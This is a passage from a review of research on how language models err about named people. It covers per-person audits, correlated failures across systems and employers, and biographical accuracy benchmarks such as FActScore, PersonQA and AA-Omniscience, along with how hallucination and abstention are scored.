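Few audits of language models follow the per-person design, especially for people who aren't famous. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) comes closest. It asked 303 residents of 19 European Union countries to check what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, associated with their names.

People can read a credit file from beginning to end, but a language model has no equivalent file, and its answers vary with the wording of the question. Staufer and Morehouse therefore built a tool that asks about each fact many times:

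1. The participant enters their full name, chooses features from a list of 50, such as eye colour or place of birth, and gives the true answers.
2. The tool shortens each true answer to its first two characters and adds 20 random two-character fragments.
3. It places every fragment at the end of five differently worded sentences, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and asks the model to complete the last word. For a feature with one true answer, this takes 105 requests.
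4. It ranks the completions by how often they appear and how probable they are, after adjusting for what the model produces about an unnamed person.
5. The participant marks the leading guesses as right or wrong.

The researchers first tried the method on eight models, using the names of 100 famous people and 100 people who don't exist. Answers were more consistent for the famous people, but consistency didn't guarantee accuracy. Many of the models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number, so an audit that measured only consistency would have counted these defaults as knowledge.

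In the study of ordinary people, participants judged 45% of GPT-4o's top guesses correct. Accuracy depended heavily on the feature.

| Feature | Participants who checked it | Guesses they marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Height | 47 | 0% |
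| Medical condition | 9 | 0% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% |
| Criminal convictions | 3 | 33% |

The features most relevant to severe errors have the least data. One of the eight people who checked GPT-4o's guess about how many people they had killed marked it wrong, as did two of the three who checked its guess about their convictions. Some of these wrong guesses could have been serious false accusations, but 11 checks are far too few to estimate a rate.

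The results also can't show how unevenly the errors fell on people. The 303 participants made 909 checks, or three each, so a person's error rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If every guess had an independent 55% chance of being wrong, about 50 participants would have seen three wrong guesses by chance. The choice of features would also distort the comparison, because someone who checked height, date of birth and occupation would appear much worse off than someone who checked sex, eye colour and native language. A per-person audit needs many questions about each person, and they should be the same for everyone.

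Guesses were right 60.8% of the time for information that participants had seen online or put there themselves, and 32.2% of the time for other information. Accuracy was 50.3% among people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% among those who thought it didn't. Having a common name made little difference to accuracy, but most of the features were personal traits, so this result is weak evidence about whether a model would attribute one John Smith's criminal record to another.

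The method may also overstate GPT-4o's accuracy in ordinary conversation, because some prompts contain the first two letters of the right answer. Staufer and Morehouse caution that their results can't predict how often such statements would appear in everyday use.

### Partial audits of named people

Some other studies use part of the design by examining one person in depth. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared a model's account of a person's life with the documentary record and found unsupported scenes in 96.7% of the days the account described. An unsupported scene isn't necessarily false, and a study of one person can't show how errors vary between people.

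Asking a model about the same person several times can show whether it repeats one error or makes different ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai. The model gave three different dates, all wrong, so its error rate for Kalai was 100%. Someone who asked twice might notice the contradiction, whereas a chatbot that repeated the same wrong date would seem more trustworthy. An audit should therefore record the wrong answers themselves as well as the error rate.

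Other studies cover more people but check little about each one or don't separate the results by person. In *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), a language model wrote profiles of Wikipedia users from their own user pages, and one of the researchers checked 50 profiles, ten in each of five languages. All 50 contained relevant information that the pages supported. Even if none contained an error, a sample of 50 couldn't rule out errors in the profiles of up to about 6% of users. The task was also easier than answering from memory, because the model was given each person's page.

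*Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) covered 1,532 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. It found that 73.1% of the death dates a model produced matched neither of two reference databases. The paper pools its scores, but grouping the same answers by philosopher would show how unevenly the errors fell, without asking the model anything new. Many benchmarks of biographical facts have similar data, though mostly about people prominent enough to have public records.

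Testers can also start with the people a chatbot names and check whether they fit the request. *Accuracy and Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Recommendations for Oculoplastic Surgeons* checked the training of doctors whom chatbots recommended as oculoplastic surgeons, who operate on the eyelids and the area around the eyes. Over 25% of the recommendations were not surgeons with that training, even when the prompts asked for the specialty by name. This kind of check is useful to patients, but it can't show which qualified surgeons the chatbots leave out.

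Research papers provide a much larger set of outputs. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimated that papers contained 146,932 references to nonexistent works in 2025 alone, and found that these references disproportionately credited prominent and male scholars. Such undeserved credit usually does less damage than a false accusation. An audit that starts from outputs finds the people whom models mention often. It would almost never include a private person whose name comes up once, when an employer looks them up.

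### Consent, recruitment and ground truth

Testing statements about private people means handling their personal information. Staufer and Morehouse obtained explicit consent from participants because their study sent participants' names and the beginnings of their true answers to the model's provider. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined when models name individuals, did not publish the models' responses because they contained personal information about people who had not provided it. It replaced the individuals' names with 26 pseudonyms and masked 66 websites named after people. These precautions protect people but prevent outsiders from checking the original statements.

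Asking for consent also affects who takes part. Staufer and Morehouse's participants were mostly young and male, countries such as Poland and Portugal were overrepresented, and participants may have been unusually willing to disclose information. In a separate survey, 155 people were most concerned about models producing their phone numbers or medical conditions, yet fewer than 3% of the people who used the tool chose to check either. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that letting participants choose what to test leaves the riskiest information under-examined.

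The FTC study avoided part of this problem because participants reviewed whole reports. Auditors of language models could ask everyone the same questions about crimes, illness and misconduct, though some people would probably refuse to take part. People who have already found a false statement about themselves might be more likely to join, which would make the audit overestimate how common such errors are.

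Even willing participants can't always say for certain whether a model's claim about them is correct. People change jobs, move house and change their political views, so a model's answer may be out of date rather than invented. Some claims are matters of opinion, such as "Anna's father was a good cook". Records can settle other questions, but they contain errors too. The FTC found errors in the credit files of one in five participants in its study. If a background check mixes up two people, an auditor could mark a chatbot's false accusation as correct.

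A question about "Jane Doe" could refer to many people, so testers might ask about "Jane Doe from Stuttgart" instead. Staufer and colleagues warn that such details can steer a model towards stereotypes. Without them, however, testers may not be able to tell whether an answer is about the participant.

Collecting answers costs little compared with checking them. *Who Gets Named* spent about $24 on model queries and other expenses, and Staufer and Morehouse paid each participant in the first of their two samples £1.35 for 10 to 15 minutes. Checking a long biography takes much more work, so some researchers use another model as the judge. *PolitNuggets* (2026) did this for biographies of political officials, then had four students re-mark the results for 40 of them. The students' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the model's. That is reasonable for comparing systems, but a model whose scores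 match people's overall can still confuse one official with a namesake. Auditors should therefore check by hand the worst cases, every apparent accusation, and some of the answers that the model marked correct, since a model that makes the same mistake as the chatbot would not flag it.

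## Studies of people whom several systems fail at once

A per-person audit of one system can show whom it fails, but not whether those people could get a correct result elsewhere. Someone whose speech is transcribed wrongly by one recogniser can try another, and a patient can seek a second opinion. Neither remedy works if the other systems fail the same people.

Suppose three systems judge the same 1,000 people, and each is wrong about 100 of them. The joint failure rate is the share of people whom every system fails. If the systems' errors are independent, the expected joint failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three are wrong about the same 100 people, it is 10%.

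| | Independent errors | Errors about the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each system | 10% | 10% |
| People whom at least one system fails | 27.1% | 10% |
| People whom all three fail | 0.1% | 10% |

Separate reports on the three systems would look the same whether their errors coincided or were independent. Which case is worse depends on the harm. A job applicant needs only one employer to accept them, so joint failure matters most. A false accusation can do damage even if only one chatbot makes it, and independent errors would affect 271 people instead of 100. But when the errors coincide, anyone who checks one chatbot's accusation against another will find it confirmed.

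### A measure of outcome homogenisation

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They showed that this can make the group's decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is the most accurate choice for each decision-maker alone. *Picking on the Same Person* turned to the people being judged. It defines outcome homogenisation as the extent to which particular individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker, and measures it with a ratio:

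homogenisation = observed joint failure rate / product of the systems' error rates

Independent errors would produce a ratio of 1. In the example above, the ratio is 100 when the errors coincide. Dividing by the error rates keeps inaccurate systems from looking homogeneous just because they are often wrong, but the ratio still depends on accuracy. Three systems that are wrong about the same 40% of people have a ratio of only 6.25, although their errors overlap completely, so the joint failure rate should appear beside the ratio.

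The researchers tested whether shared training data increases homogenisation. Using US census data, they trained separate models to predict whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. The models learned either from the same people's records or from different records drawn at random from the dataset. Sharing records generally produced more homogenisation, both here and in other datasets, including one of German loans, but the difference sometimes disappeared or reversed. Homogenisation was consistently higher for individuals than for racial groups, whose values were near 1, so comparing only groups would have shown almost no homogenisation.

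Sharing a model gave less consistent results. The researchers built classifiers that predicted from photos of celebrities whether they were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some classifiers started from CLIP, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, and others learned from the celebrity photos alone. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the classifiers trained only on the celebrity photos failed the same people more often than those that shared CLIP. The researchers suspect that these classifiers picked up quirks of the dataset because they lacked CLIP's broader training. Among the classifiers that used CLIP, adding a simple classifier on top of the unchanged model produced more homogenisation than retraining it.

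In all of these experiments, each model had a different task. If one model gets a person's employment status wrong and another gets their insurance status wrong, that person is not quite in the same position as an applicant rejected by two employers.

### Commercial systems and their joint failures

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compares systems that do the same task. It records the results in a grid, with a row for each case and a column for each system, and counts the rows in which every system is wrong. It covers three tasks and eleven datasets in total, with three commercial systems for each task, from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The table shows five of the datasets. If the systems' errors were independent, their joint failure rate would be the product of their three error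 rates.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | Joint failure if independent | Observed joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (spoken digits) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| FLUENT (spoken commands) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |
| FER+ (emotions in faces) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| WAIMAI (positive or negative text) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% |

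On all eleven datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The rate of joint failure was often about half the error rate of the most accurate system, so when that system got a case wrong, trying both of the others would have helped only about half the time. But each case is a recording, photo or text rather than a person, so a joint failure could come from one bad recording of someone whom all three systems usually understand.

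Toups and colleagues also asked whether improving one system helped where the others failed. They examined every case between 2020 and 2022 where a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. On average, both other systems also got 27% of the cases wrong that the improved system could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix. Amazon's system for judging texts reduced its error rate on WAIMAI by 2.5 percentage points in a year. It fixed its errors on 78 texts that all three systems had got wrong, but made new errors on 78 others that its two competitors also got wrong, so the number of joint failures did not fall.

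People share errors too. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' judgements coincided even more than those of two AI models. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone, but the models' joint failure rate was 8.2 percentage points above the rate expected from independent failures for the darkest skin tones, and 1.5 points below it for the lightest.

### Errors that language models share

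*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared company and design.

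Shared mistakes are a problem for audits in which one model checks another. Kim and colleagues replaced the answer key with the answers of the model acting as judge. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

Comparing models in pairs still doesn't give the joint failure rate. Suppose that in the opening example, any two of the three systems have ten failures in common, the number independence predicts. All three systems then fail ten people if those ten are the same for every pair, but nobody if the pairs' groups of ten don't overlap. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models in one test, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, a joint failure rate of 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted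 only 2.3%. With just 17 such problems, the true joint failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 real patients' cases, chosen because they were unusual. All seven failed on 11 of the cases, so asking another of the systems would not help such a patient. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the second fracture.

How much different systems' errors overlap varies by task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in 568 forecasts, while human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 other tasks, although the errors of several other models were closely correlated.

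Models can also agree on invented facts. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), one model made up a multiple-choice question about something that doesn't exist, and another answered it. The second model chose the intended answer more often than the 25% expected by chance, especially when both models came from the same family. The questions had no true answers, though their wording may have hinted at the intended ones.

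### When a case is hard for every system

Systems can fail together without sharing any flaw, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 20% of people are hard to judge, and each of three systems is wrong about 40% of them but only 2.5% of everyone else. Each system's overall error rate is then 10%. Even if the systems err independently within each group, all three fail 1.3% of people, about 13 times the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent across the whole population.

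Toups and colleagues tested this explanation and found that it accounted for part of the overlap. In FER+, where ten people had labelled each face, joint failures were more common when the labellers disagreed about the emotion, but they still exceeded the independent rate for the least ambiguous faces. The skin images fit the explanation better. On the 356 images that both dermatologists judged correctly, the models' joint failures matched the independent rate, and the excess appeared where both dermatologists were wrong. Toups and colleagues also fitted a model like the example above to the eleven datasets. It reproduced the results only when about a quarter of the cases had error rates around 3.5 times the average.

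Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raised a stronger challenge by reanalysing the question sets that Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated how able each model was and how easy each question was, using a formula from educational testing:

probability that model j answers question i correctly = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how much ability matters for that question, and Φ turns the total into a probability. They then checked whether models were still right and wrong together more often than this formula predicted. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

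However, nobody knows a question's difficulty in advance, so the formula must estimate it from the models' answers. Jo and colleagues showed how this can go wrong by training 40 very similar models to predict people's incomes. When these models were analysed alone, their errors seemed uncorrelated, because the formula treated every case they all got wrong as hard. The correlation appeared once the researchers added other kinds of models that succeeded on some of those cases. Similarly, if every chatbot in a test falsely calls one man a murderer, the analysis could classify him as a hard case and find no shared error.

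Jo and colleagues proved that a flexible enough formula can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend testing a diverse set of models, deciding in advance which causes of agreement count as expected, and reporting whether the conclusion changes under other reasonable choices. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes a narrower approach, comparing how often two models give the same wrong answer to a question with how often other models agree on a wrong answer to it. This adjusts for questions where one wrong answer is especially tempting.

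Toups and colleagues point out that the person affected suffers the same joint failure whatever its cause. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. If the systems share a flaw, using more varied systems could help. If a man's records are sparse or he shares his name with a criminal, another system may do no better, though each could still abstain instead of accusing him.

### Following applicants across employers

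Researchers have come closest to following the same people across systems in hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants whom its model ranked highest. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that language models excluded 17.3% of applicants from every job, with rates from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. The overall rate was 5.6% for base models, which haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants.

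*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real decisions on about 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all through the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and the vendor's algorithms used the results to recommend them or not for each position. The algorithms differed between most positions but reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days.

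Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them. The algorithms rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and at that rate ten independent decisions would all be rejections only about 0.02% of the time. This comparison is rough because some positions were more selective than others, but Bommasani and colleagues still found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce after accounting for each position's own rate. They then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the algorithms, and every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52.

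Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Kline and colleagues had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, assuming that companies decided independently gave an accurate prediction of how often an applicant heard from no company. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own data may come from relying on one vendor. But Kline and colleagues had designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of those differences.

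Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether shared algorithms exclude more people. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90, though which ten may differ. This is a good reason not to read the simulated exclusion rates as forecasts of unemployment. The argument doesn't apply to false statements or missed diagnoses, because correcting an error about one person doesn't require making one about somebody else.

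Lending raises the same concern, since banks that share a method could all turn down the same borrower. The 2025 review *Systemizing Multiplicity* describes the worry that one standard outcome could spread across a whole sector. The German loan experiment in *Picking on the Same Person* doesn't test this directly, because its models made different predictions about each loan and did not represent competing banks.

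The pymetrics data link each person's results across employers but don't record who would have done the job well, so they can show how often several employers reject the same person but not how often those rejections are mistakes. Most of the language-model tests use exam questions with known answers, but the questions aren't about particular people. To measure how often several systems are wrong about the same person, researchers need each system's output about that person and a verified answer.

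## Benchmarks of factual accuracy about named people

Benchmarks of biographical facts check a model's statements about some named people against a record. They usually report only an average, but they also provide good evidence that language models make more mistakes about obscure people than about famous ones.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, measured how much of a model-written biography is true. They worked in five steps:

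1. They drew 183 people from Wikidata, a public database, all of whom had Wikipedia pages. They sampled evenly across four world regions and five levels of fame, which they judged by mentions in Wikipedia and views of the person's page.
2. They asked a model for a biography of each person and set aside any response in which it declined.
3. They split each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements containing one piece of information each. A language model drafted the split and human annotators corrected it.
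4. Other annotators compared each fact with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant to the person.
5. They calculated the share of supported facts in each biography and averaged these shares:

FActScore = mean over biographies of (supported facts / all facts)

ChatGPT's biographies made about 35 factual claims each. A biography's score is the percentage of its claims that Wikipedia supports, so one with 28 supported claims out of 35 scores 80%. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58.3% overall, and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, scored 42.5%. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

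The averages hid large differences between people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI's score also fell, by half, even though it could have found the person's Wikipedia page by searching. These models are long out of date, so the figures are now useful mainly as evidence that accuracy is lower for more obscure people.

Step 5 contains a per-person error rate, since each person has one biography with its own score. Anyone with the data could sort the 183 scores and calculate CVaR instead of the mean. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the test, describes a different last step, in which testers divide the total number of supported facts by the total number generated. Suppose a model writes 90 true facts about one person and ten false ones about another. Averaging by biography gives 50%, but pooling the facts gives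 90%, so pooling would hide errors about people with short biographies.

The labels also don't distinguish confusing two people from harmless digression. When a model asked about John Estes described the actor William Estes instead, the annotators marked those facts irrelevant, the same label they used for digressions. Irrelevant facts lower the score as much as unsupported ones. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained at least one sentence that had nothing to do with the person, often because the system had copied unrelated search results. The annotators themselves sometimes disagreed because two people had similar names, such as Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso.

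Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker. It finds relevant Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge whether each claim is true. The best versions came within two percentage points of the human score. However, the version that came closest for ChatGPT's biographies was worse at judging individual claims than another version. It rejected true claims about as often as it accepted false ones, so these errors roughly cancelled out in the score, whereas the other version accepted too many false claims.

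### The same biographies in 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reused FActScore's requests for biographies but checked the responses with OpenAI's o3 model. One copy of o3 listed the factual claims in each response, and another searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure. The table gives error rates from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

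| Model | With web browsing | Without web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 5.7% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | 1.0% | 3.7% |

GPT-5's 1.0% error rate isn't directly comparable with the 42% implied by ChatGPT's 2023 score, because the 2023 test counted true facts as errors if they were missing from Wikipedia. When Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about obscure people, they found that three were true. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is sounder because the same checker assessed both, and it shows a large improvement with or without browsing. But at an error rate of 1%, a few mistakes by the checker could change the result considerably.

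OpenAI did not break these results down by how well known the people were. As with Systems A and B, an average of 1.0% could mean that most biographies contain a small error or that a few are almost entirely wrong. The second possibility is worth checking because, in the 2023 results, PerplexityAI had a much higher error rate about obscure people than about well-known ones, even though it could search.

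### PersonQA

OpenAI has also used short questions about people. In its first system card for o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, OpenAI (2024) included a test called BirthdayFacts. GPT-4o guessed the wrong birthday 45% of the time, and an early version of o1 did 32% of the time. By December, the updated card (OpenAI, 2024) had replaced BirthdayFacts with PersonQA, which covers a wider range of facts.

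PersonQA became well known in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3 and o4-mini. Both models had much higher hallucination rates on it than o1.

| PersonQA, April 2025 | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong (OpenAI's hallucination rate) | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |

The last row assumes that OpenAI divided wrong answers by all questions, as it did for SimpleQA, a similar test of about 4,000 short factual questions. That row probably consists mostly of questions that a model declined to answer.

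OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world. It suggested that o3 made more claims, and therefore more correct and more incorrect ones, but said that the cause needed further research. The table only partly supports this explanation. o3 left 29 percentage points fewer questions unanswered than o1, and its share of correct answers was 12 points higher and its share of wrong answers 17 points higher. But when o3 answered, it was wrong about 36% of the time, compared with 25% for o1. Answering more questions with the same reliability would not have raised this error rate.

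A model can also answer nearly every question and still have a fairly low error rate if it has learned enough facts. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, answered 78% of PersonQA's questions correctly and 19% incorrectly, which leaves 3% for abstentions. GPT-4.5 therefore came close to o1's hallucination rate while declining far fewer questions.

OpenAI describes the question set in one sentence, as questions and publicly available facts about people. It has not said how many questions there are, who they are about, how many there are per person or how it grades the answers. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that no further details seemed to be available, and doubted that one internal score justified dozens of headlines about the new models.

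The secrecy makes changes in the scores hard to interpret. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate for o4-mini of 48% in April 2025 and 36% that August, with the same accuracy both times. GPT-4o's rate went from 30% in December 2024 to 52% in February 2025, and its February accuracy and hallucination rate are identical to those of the much weaker GPT-4o-mini in December. OpenAI warns that scores can vary because it updates its models after release. Outsiders can't tell whether such updates explain these changes or whether the questions, the grading or a table label changed.

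OpenAI appears to have moved away from PersonQA. It still reported PersonQA results in August 2025 for its gpt-oss models, which got 49% and 53% of the questions wrong without browsing. The section on hallucinations in the GPT-5 system card, from the same month, did not include the test, and in October OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* used only SimpleQA. The company's 2026 cards, which a later section covers, report errors in conversations that users had flagged.

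### Why errors gather on obscure people

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, offers a mathematical explanation for errors about little-known people. It studies base models, which have learned only to imitate a large body of text, and proves that, under certain conditions, a base model's error rate on a type of fact is at least roughly the share of the training examples that appear only once.

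Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. Knowing someone's name and job doesn't help anyone guess their date of birth, so a model either saw the date in training or has to guess. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 times. Eighty of the mentions concern a few celebrities, whose birthdays come up repeatedly, and the other 20 concern 20 people who appear once each. The argument then has three steps:

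1. The share of examples that appear only once is a good estimate of how often the next example will be completely new. This is a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday mentions are one-offs, about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays were not in the training text at all.
2. The model has no information about those people's birthdays. All 365 dates are equally likely, so it will be wrong 364 times out of 365 if it names one.
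3. Training rewards the model for imitating the text, and the text states birthdays instead of admitting ignorance. The model therefore also produces a date, and is wrong about 20% of the time overall.

The formal proof uses the model as a lie detector. Imagine a mixture that is half true statements and half random false ones. The detector accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. For people who were missing from the training text, the model spreads its probability evenly over all dates, so the detector rejects the true date along with the false ones. These wrongly rejected statements make up half of 20%, or 10%, of the mixture. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's own error rate is at least about twice its error rate as a detector, which gives 20% again. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

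error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that appear only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration by comparing how often its statements and the training statements exceed the detector's threshold. For birthdays, m is 364, so the second term is only about half a percentage point. With 100 million examples, the third term is about 1.5 percentage points. If s is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, its error rate is therefore at least about 18%.

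In this account, the number of people who appear once in the training text indicates how many never appear in it. Those who appear once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, because it may have memorised their birthdays. A model that memorised all of its training text would make no errors about celebrities and would be wrong almost every time about people outside that text. Its errors would be nearly as concentrated as System B's, although the theorem concerns only the average.

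The result assumes that the facts are arbitrary, with each answer independent of the others, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training text. The proof also assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, but such mistakes would tend to make the model's errors more common. The most important condition is calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that training pushes base models towards a small δ, but later training can increase it. A chatbot that answered only questions in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, so the theorem doesn't show that errors about obscure people are inevitable in a finished product.

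It also explains invented birthdays better than invented crimes. The question of whether someone has a criminal conviction has only one wrong answer, so m is 1 and the second term is 2, or 200 percentage points. The bound then falls below zero and rules nothing out. Convictions also aren't arbitrary in the way birthdays are. Most people have none, so a model with no information about a person could usually be right by answering no. If it calls the person a murderer instead, the error must have another cause, such as conflation with a namesake or a misleading question.

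### Accuracy, errors and abstention

Later training could teach models to abstain when they don't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage it. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, even a wild guess has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

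Models with similar accuracy on SimpleQA can have very different error rates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and a smaller version of GPT-5 answered 22%, so ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions incorrectly and abstained on 1%, while the GPT-5 model answered 26% incorrectly and abstained on 52%.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. With a nine-point penalty, a guess with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so abstaining, which scores zero, is better.

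AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the one-point penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, such as law, health and software engineering. It is not a test about people, but it measures whether models guess when they lack knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines three scores:

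- *Accuracy*: correct answers divided by all questions.
- *Hallucination rate*: wrong answers divided by all the questions that the model did not get right, including those it answered partially or declined.
- *Net score*: the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, which runs from −100 to 100.

At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published figures and the definitions.

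| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | about 22% | about 5% |
| Hallucination rate | about 70% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68 correctly and about 22 of the other 32 (roughly 70%) incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 59 correctly but only about five incorrectly, because it declines to answer most of the others. A year earlier, by contrast, Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, and the best models scored only slightly above zero overall (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

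*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article, wrongly defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, but under that definition the right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the questions. The rate is actually the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. The model therefore answered 88% of the remaining 46% incorrectly, or about 40% of all questions.

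The hallucination rate can mislead even when it is correctly understood. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and ten wrong and declines 30, for a rate of 25%. If it then becomes able to answer 20 of the declined questions correctly, the rate rises to 50%, although it makes no new mistakes. A model that can answer few questions correctly can also get a low rate by declining most of the others. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

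Whether o3 or o4-mini looks worse on PersonQA depends on how errors are measured. OpenAI reports wrong answers as a share of all questions, which was 48% for o4-mini and 33% for o3. Artificial Analysis' measure leaves out the questions a model got right and takes the share of the rest that it answered wrongly instead of declining. On this measure o3 was worse, at about 80% against 75%, because it got more questions right and rarely declined the rest.

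For a private person, how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't know the correct one may matter more than its overall accuracy. A model that knows a lot about law and medicine can know nothing about a particular plumber, so every question about the plumber tests whether it will abstain. If models behaved towards such people as they do on AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 would make false statements far more often than Gemini 4 Carbon, even though Claude knows more. AA-Omniscience results can't confirm this, because a model may be more cautious about named individuals than about software.

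The one-point penalty is also too lenient for accusations. It rewards answering whenever the model is more than 50% confident, so a model that was 60% sure someone had committed fraud would improve its expected score by making the accusation. Requiring 99% confidence would mean deducting 99 points for a false accusation.

### Severity and people without public records

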